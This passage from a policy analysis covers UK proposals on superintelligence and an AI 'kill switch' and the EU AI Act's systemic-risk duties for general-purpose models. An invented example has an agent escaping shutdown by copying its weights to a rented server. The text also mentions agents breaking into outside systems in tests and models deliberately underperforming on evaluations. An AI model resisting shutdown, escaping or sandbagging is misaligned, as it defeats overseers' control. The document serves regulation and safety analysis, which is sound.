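The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a more drastic proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill. Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives a longer extract from his speech.

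ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, whereas most definitions compare a system with human abilities. Under the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

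This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and a court can understand it. Oddly, it would also outlaw a system that always obeyed its owners if that system were able to overpower the police, because the test is what a system can do, not what it is likely to do. A fairly narrow AI program that could disable every police radio in the country might also qualify, though few people would call it superintelligent. The larger difficulty is that a prosecutor could prove the capability with confidence only after someone had built the system, which is too late for a law meant to prevent its construction.

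ControlAI's draft therefore also regulates three kinds of precursor to superintelligence.

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, and the technology secretary would have to list computing power as one. Ministers could designate large suppliers, which would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each received, and its purpose where known. Any supplier that suspected a customer of using its computing power for an offence under the bill would have to report this.
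- **Skills** are capabilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, and development of high-risk technology such as biological weapons. In each case the system must be able to act without meaningful human direction. Ministers would prescribe precautions that developers must take to avoid materially improving these skills, such as filtering training data.
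- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The draft names automated AI research and development, in which AI systems choose or shape the research and no person approves each material stage in advance.

Intentionally pursuing an accelerant would be an offence, as would intentionally or recklessly developing a superintelligent system. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed. Good intentions would be no defence to a charge of intentional development.

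The rules on precursors would affect AI companies much sooner than the ban itself. The draft treats work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. On a plain reading, a company that deliberately trained a model to break into computer networks more effectively could commit the main offence, even if it planned to sell the model to defenders. ControlAI might reply that this is the intention, since the skill is dangerous whoever pays for it. But UK ministers want to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, and a model that finds weaknesses well is likely to be good at exploiting them.

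The register of computing power is easier to defend. It would give officials much of the information that the reporting duty ministers suggested in 2023 would have provided, and it doesn't depend on an agreed definition of superintelligence.

The government had decided against the bill before Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers nevertheless urged Burnham to support a ban, The Jakarta Post reported in October in *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).

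The Commons listed the bill, which is still a proposal, for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November 2026. No account of a debate or vote that day seems to have appeared, and the government had not announced any change in its position by 4 December.

### The proposed emergency shutdown power

Sobel had already tried a narrower approach in May 2026, when he proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of essential services. The amendment would let ministers shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to life, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. They would get as much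 notice of a shutdown as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government rejected the idea. Mondaq reported that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true, but the amendments made a narrower claim. Although a shutdown order could not stop a copy of a model in another country, it could stop one that was attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough, and ministers do not obviously have another quick way to do that. A more practical objection is that the same data centre might also host hospital records and payment systems, so closing it could itself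 cause serious harm.

### The October measures

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the government's main legislation in this area, and it was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026. It would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The bill regulates the potential victims of attacks and, as the government has described it, would not require developers to test their models or report one that had escaped.

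Narayan suggested in his October speech that ministers might extend it. They would consider amendments on loss of control and on how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials would also work with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His speech followed several cases in which agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

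Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a water company, the water company would then have to report the attack, but the developer would not. If the agent escaped without attacking anyone, there might be no report at all, although officials would learn a lot from such a near miss. Her objection seems right about the measures as announced, and ministers could answer it by extending the reporting duty to developers.

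### The November warning and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In it, they warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They said it "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models.

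The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes these passages.

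Some of the Institute's evidence came from cyber tests, which had shown that the length of the tasks AI could complete without help was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. This is good evidence of rapid progress in hacking but only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because a model might carry out a long cyberattack and still be poor at choosing which research to pursue.

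Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and said that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Such a committee can settle disputes between departments and speed up decisions but has no power over companies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

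The same release includes a promise to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham believed AI tools had enabled. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The release does not mention the possible loss-of-control amendments from October or a separate bill on frontier AI.

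Burnham's largest proposal was a "Manchester Compact" between the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The compact's four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The Institute is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

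The compact has no agreed text, and ministers have not said whether it would be legally binding. At home, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. The UK was therefore asking other countries to agree that developers should report incidents and accept outside checks before it had legally required its own developers to do either.

International agreement may be worth waiting for, since UK law does not reach most frontier developers. But the Manchester summit is not until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. That is almost exactly a year after the letter, and the Institute measures the changes the letter discussed in months. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act. The same month, the Commons committee's *Guardrails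 for Growth* had argued that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards in the UK.

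## How the EU's risk tiers came to include systemic risk

The EU has a binding law for developers of the most powerful AI models, which UK governments have so far only considered or promised. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with rules for particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but none for general-purpose models. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later proposed adding these models, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recounts. The final law therefore classifies most AI products by their intended use, but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

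### Tiers based on intended purpose

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few practices, including social scoring and manipulation that causes people significant harm. A July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended the bans to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

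Below the bans is the high-risk tier. It covers systems that are part of a product EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, and systems with a purpose in a sensitive area, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to this tier. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

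A third set of rules covers transparency. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Other systems, such as spam filters, are in the minimal tier, where the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Al-Maamari counts four tiers, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) counts three because it does not treat the transparency rules as a separate tier.

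A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same image-recognition software could be minimal-risk in a photo album and high-risk in a cancer scanner. This makes sense for most products, because their purpose determines who could get hurt. But the tiers rest on legislators' general judgement about kinds of use, and the Commission has never published a method for calculating the risk, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out.

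General-purpose models don't fit this scheme. Suppose a company sells a model for writing emails, summarising reports and fixing software, and the model can also guide a novice through making a nerve agent, which the company's terms of use forbid. The model's intended purpose, office work, is neither a banned practice nor on the high-risk list. The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" mainly as something the provider of a high-risk system must plan for, so the possibility of misuse would not move the model into the high-risk tier. Under the 2021 design, the company would have had to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine.

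Regulating a model developer's customers would not help with systemic risk, since a firm that built a recruitment tool on the model would have no reason to test the model's chemistry capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that systemic risk concerns capabilities that could have widespread effects before anyone deploys the model for a specific purpose.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

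The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and to let the Commission work out the details later. A developer's duties would still have depended on how customers might use its system. The Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted for separate duties on developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. These developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, however customers used their models.

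Companies and researchers had been lobbying on both sides. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research body, published a brief backed by more than 50 experts and organisations. It argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI throughout its development, not only when a customer applied it.

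The most serious opposition came late, in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. They also had domestic AI companies to protect. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to compete with American developers, and both opposed strict rules for models. The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave foundation models out of the law.

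The two sides reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May. It entered into force that August. Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open-source models, and developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, so the three governments got a version of their codes, but one backed by legal duties.

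The argument for regulating applications was reasonable for most harms, such as a biased loan decision, which happens at the bank. It was weaker for nerve agents, because a person who uses a model to make one is a criminal, and no regulator supervises which software criminals use.

### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a kind of "risk", which the Act defines elsewhere as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition sets no minimum for either, so a very unlikely disaster can count if it would be severe enough.

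A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, this excludes any danger that less advanced models pose to the same degree. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects that large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output can cause widespread disruption whether or not the model is among the most advanced.

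Their objection is less of a problem for catastrophic harms, since useful help with a new pathogen probably does require an advanced model. But comparing a model with the most advanced ones creates a different problem, because the standard rises as models improve. If a model released in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, and ten better models appeared by 2028, the older model would no longer match the most advanced ones, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

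The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act refers to the market because the EU passed it mainly under its treaty power to harmonise the internal market. This requirement probably excludes very little, since any catastrophe in Europe would affect the market. "Reasonably foreseeable" could cause more argument, because no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control and a developer might claim that nobody could reasonably foresee such an escape.

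Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and its final users. A dangerous capability easily meets this test because every product built on the model may inherit it. A model that copied itself out of a laboratory would spread without any customers, so the wording allows a lawyer to argue that this is not propagation across the value chain, though that argument seems too literal.

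The definition ties systemic risk to a single model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues explain that financial regulators have long been more concerned with how one failure spreads to other institutions. Suppose thousands of fairly ordinary AI agents from different companies reacted to the same false signal and brought down payment systems across Europe. That event could fall outside the definition if none of the models involved had high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act does better. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires them to examine listed categories of systemic risk regardless of how advanced their technology is.

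### Recital 110 and the words that are missing

The Act's legislators explained what they meant by systemic risk in Recital 110. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of reasoning before a law's articles. They have no binding force by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles.

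Recital 110 starts with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" had identified:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including models that make weapons easier to develop or acquire
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
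- "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- models that use tools to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure

The phrase about control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed to about five weeks before the political deal on the Act. Because the legislators foresaw loss of control, a developer would now find it hard to claim that it was unforeseeable. The mention of self-replication also weakens the narrow reading of "value chain".

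The words "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the definition of systemic risk, in Recital 110, or in the articles and annex that determine which models present it. The largest event the recital describes, a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", would be a very large harm but well short of human extinction.

The law still covers extinction despite the omission, because a risk to everyone's life is a risk to public health and to "society as a whole", and the recital's list is expressly not exhaustive. The omission also makes enforcement easier in one respect, because the Commission never has to show that a model could end humanity, or kill some minimum number of people, before the systemic-risk duties apply.

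The disadvantage is that the Act has no separate class for the worst outcomes. The risk that a model will spread discriminatory content and the risk that it will help cause a pandemic are both systemic risks, and the definition of systemic risk doesn't specify which a developer should deal with first. The Act's definition of risk helps somewhat because it includes severity. In a 2023 white paper, UK ministers named existential risk but attached no duties to it. The EU's wording is milder, but it matters more to a developer deciding what it must do before a release because it carries duties.

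### How a model is classified

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is classified as presenting systemic risk if technical evaluation, including benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. To make the first criterion workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. US state laws that use a compute threshold generally set it ten times higher.

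The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. The notification must include the amount of compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. According to Recital 112, developers can know a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it because they reserve computing power well in advance. Early notification gives officials some warning, which matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

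A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer must support this argument with evidence, and the classification stands if the Commission is not persuaded. A very large model that could only translate between languages might be a candidate, although a model that narrow might not be general-purpose.

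The Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if they have new reasons.

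### The arithmetic of 10^25

Engineers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

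Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, so training would have passed 10^25 about a quarter of the way through. Anyone who knew the planned size of the model and its data could have predicted this before training began.

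If Meta had trained a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data, training would have used about 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, below the threshold. With that much data, a model needs roughly 107 billion parameters to cross it. The formula is an approximation, so a developer near the threshold would need a more careful count. The European Commission (2025) added an annex on training compute to its guidelines for developers.

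### What the threshold catches and misses

In 2023, when the negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 computing operations used in training, very few models exceeded it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had counted more than 30. The threshold now covers some models that are no longer among the most advanced. This is partly a benefit, because a dangerous model remains subject to the duties after better ones appear.

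The models that the compute threshold misses are a bigger concern. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model performed about as well as leading closed models. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold. Hacker and colleagues note that advances in efficiency and reinforcement learning were undermining the compute test before it came into effect. They add that smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure may escape it too.

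A further problem is that Recital 111 counts the compute a developer uses to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but not the compute the model uses to answer questions after release. Many recent models do better on difficult problems when they reason for longer, and an operator can also run hundreds of copies together. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do when someone pays for more computing time.

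Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For the Llama model above, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone could strip the safeguards from an openly published model with a tiny fraction of this. The legislators listed "the potential to remove guardrails" in Recital 110, so the original developer should consider it, but the person who removes them may have no duties under this part of the Act.

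Specialised scientific models may fall outside the systemic-risk rules because only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model that generates proteins, and argues that tying the test to human language obstructs the law's purpose, since biological risk is central to what the legislators wanted to prevent. This objection is persuasive, particularly because Annex XIII includes biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider.

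Designation is the Act's main way of addressing these gaps. The Commission could designate a model like DeepSeek's based on its benchmark results, and the annex lets officials consider a model's autonomy and access to tools, which compute does not measure. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new Act. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

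Designation by the Commission should work reasonably well for a famous model, but it is less reassuring for an obscure one. A developer that trained a model with less than 10^25 FLOP might not notify anyone, even though Article 52 seems to require it if the model in fact has high-impact capabilities. The Commission or its panel would then have to discover the danger, probably after release. If the weights were already public, designation could place duties on the developer but could not recover the copies.

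### What the Act excludes

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, which limited what the legislators could regulate. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, a model on general sale remains subject to the Act even if an army also buys it. A system built only for an army is exempt, however dangerous it is.

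The Act does not cover models built and used solely for scientific research, or research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release. Without some exclusion of this kind, universities might need compliance staff to run experiments. But the largest models can be dangerous before release, as shown in 2026 when agents attacked outside systems during tests.

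If the escaped model in the earlier UK example had belonged to a company in Paris instead of London, the company could argue that it was testing an unreleased model, which the Act exempts. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a closed test doesn't clearly count as that. The Commission would have a good chance of knowing that the model existed, because the duty to notify can arise during training. It also takes the view in its guidelines that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, so it could argue that a developer planning a European release has to manage systemic risk from then on.

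A company that never intended to sell the model would have a stronger defence. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should start when a developer places a model on the market, and should not apply to some purely internal uses. The same recital states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". These statements are hard to reconcile, and since a recital cannot override the articles, the second may not be enough to bring an unreleased model under the Act. The question has become more pressing as developers use their best models internally to build the next ones, because a company could run such a model for months, in Paris or in California, before providing it to any customer in Europe.

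## What the EU requires of the largest models and how it is enforced

Under Article 55 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), a company that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market has four main duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

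These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a company must run, how much risk is too much, or how many days the company has to report an incident. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of this detail.

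### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Thirteen independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for companies whose models present systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

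The European Commission and the AI Board, a committee of the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories get more predictable treatment because the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

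By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Code had about 26 signatories in August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, but these large developers were still on the list a year later. The list did not include the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

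Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it made the same commitments on catastrophic risk as Google. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it restricted innovation. Meta must still meet every duty in Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but officials have no agreed checklist for judging whether it complies.

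### From the safety framework to the model report

A signatory first writes a safety framework, its plan for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when one of the company's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

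Before release, the company must also carry out a full risk assessment. The company identifies the risks, and for each one it gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a percentage and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate". If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. During training, it can rely on lighter, automated tests at points it chooses in advance, such as set levels of training compute.

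Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company must give them suitable access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. The company can skip outside testing if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty.

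A company can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". A model released before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves work on minor releases, but the first comparison may be with a model that no outsider has tested.

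The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report. It must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions in which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model.

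For its most capable models, a company generally has to update the report every six months. It must also update the report if a serious incident or near miss undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe.

The Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
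| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The London company in the earlier example had no clear duty to tell anyone about its escaped model. A signatory to the Code would have five days to report such an escape to the AI Office. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development.

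A signatory's security must be good enough to stop a team of about ten experienced hackers who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also protect against insiders, among whom Samwald and colleagues include AI models. The Code does not explicitly require protection against a hostile state, although a company has to consider other attackers it expects. These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model, but it makes less sense for escape, because a weaker model could still do damage if it copied itself out.

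### The four risks every signatory must assess

Companies have to look for any systemic risk their models might pose, including risks to the environment or from concentration of power. They must always assess four:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, increases the damage from one, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
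- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A company can't avoid this work by arguing that one of the four risks is too speculative. It must define risk tiers for each of them based on what a model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

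The Code lists possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the ability to create or improve AI systems on its own. Its definition of loss of control does not require deaths or a minimum amount of damage, so a company has to consider even an escaped model that has done no harm yet. The definition also covers permanent human disempowerment, but neither the Code nor the Act has a separate category for it.

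### Working through loss of control

Suppose a company in Paris wants to release an AI agent that writes software. It has to turn the abstract idea of loss of control into something it can test. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template with sample tiers, scenarios and evaluations that companies can adapt. The scenario and figures below are invented.

The company begins with a scenario in which an agent working on an internal server finds a message saying that an engineer will shut it down before it finishes its task. The agent copies its weights to a rented server and continues there.

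Next, the company defines three tiers. A tier 1 model can carry out some steps of this escape, such as renting a server, when someone tells it to. A tier 2 model can carry out each step without help. A tier 3 model completes the whole escape in at least 20% of attempts in a realistic simulation. The company decides not to release a tier 3 model without strong additional safeguards.

The testers then run the simulation 40 times, using a version of the model with few safeguards and the best tools they can give it. The model escapes twice, a success rate of 5%. Because 40 attempts is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.6% to 17%. The model might also have recognised the test and deliberately performed badly. The Code requires companies to minimise this risk, but no known method can rule it out.

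The company also has to include a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. If it doubles the measured rate of 5%, it gets 10%, well below the 20% limit, and can release the model. If it instead doubles the top of the confidence interval, it gets 34% and has to treat the risk as unacceptable for now. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, and the company could argue for either calculation.

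In the second case, the company must hold the model back or restrict it, and add safeguards. It might limit how much data can leave its servers. If the model's weights take up one terabyte, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day means the agent would need 100 days to copy them out, which would give engineers time to notice. The company would then test whether the agent could get around the limit. If it couldn't, the company could decide that the remaining risk was acceptable and proceed, even though the agent was no less capable.

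### How much the company decides

In this example, the company chose the scenario, the number of trials, the 20% limit and the margin. Another signatory could set its limit at 2% or 50%. The Code requires tiers that the company can measure, at least one tier that the model has not reached, and a written justification. It does not set a maximum acceptable chance of losing control of a model or causing a pandemic.

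Critics can fairly object that companies set their own limits, since a company racing a competitor has a reason to choose a generous limit or a small margin. British MPs raised the same concern about the UK's voluntary arrangements, and it also applies in the EU, where the law is binding but still lets companies set a version of their own limits.

The reply is that methods for testing models change quickly, so any number officials wrote into the Code in 2025 might have been badly wrong by 2026. Companies also know their own models best. The AI Office can read a company's justification and challenge it, which outsiders usually can't do under a purely voluntary policy. The Code includes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, so a company shouldn't treat missing evidence as proof of safety.

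This reply is more convincing for test methods than for the level of acceptable risk. Engineers are well placed to choose how to simulate an escape, but how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear is a political question. Nuclear regulators publish numerical targets for how rare serious accidents should be. The Commission could give similar guidance on AI without prescribing the tests, although any figure for loss of control would be much less reliable than one for a reactor.

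### The AI Office, the scientific panel and national authorities

The EU's AI Office is responsible for monitoring systemic risk from AI models. It receives the frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Because it is part of the Commission, its findings can lead to binding decisions, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute can only advise ministers and developers.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then designate the model as posing systemic risk, as the law firm Steptoe explains,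 or investigate it, but it doesn't have to do either. No qualified alert seems to have become public by 4 December 2026.

National authorities have a small role in supervising these models. They mainly oversee AI systems, the products that companies build on models. If a bank in Munich used a biased system to assess loan applications, a German authority would deal with it. The AI Office would be responsible if the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. National authorities may also receive incident reports from model developers.

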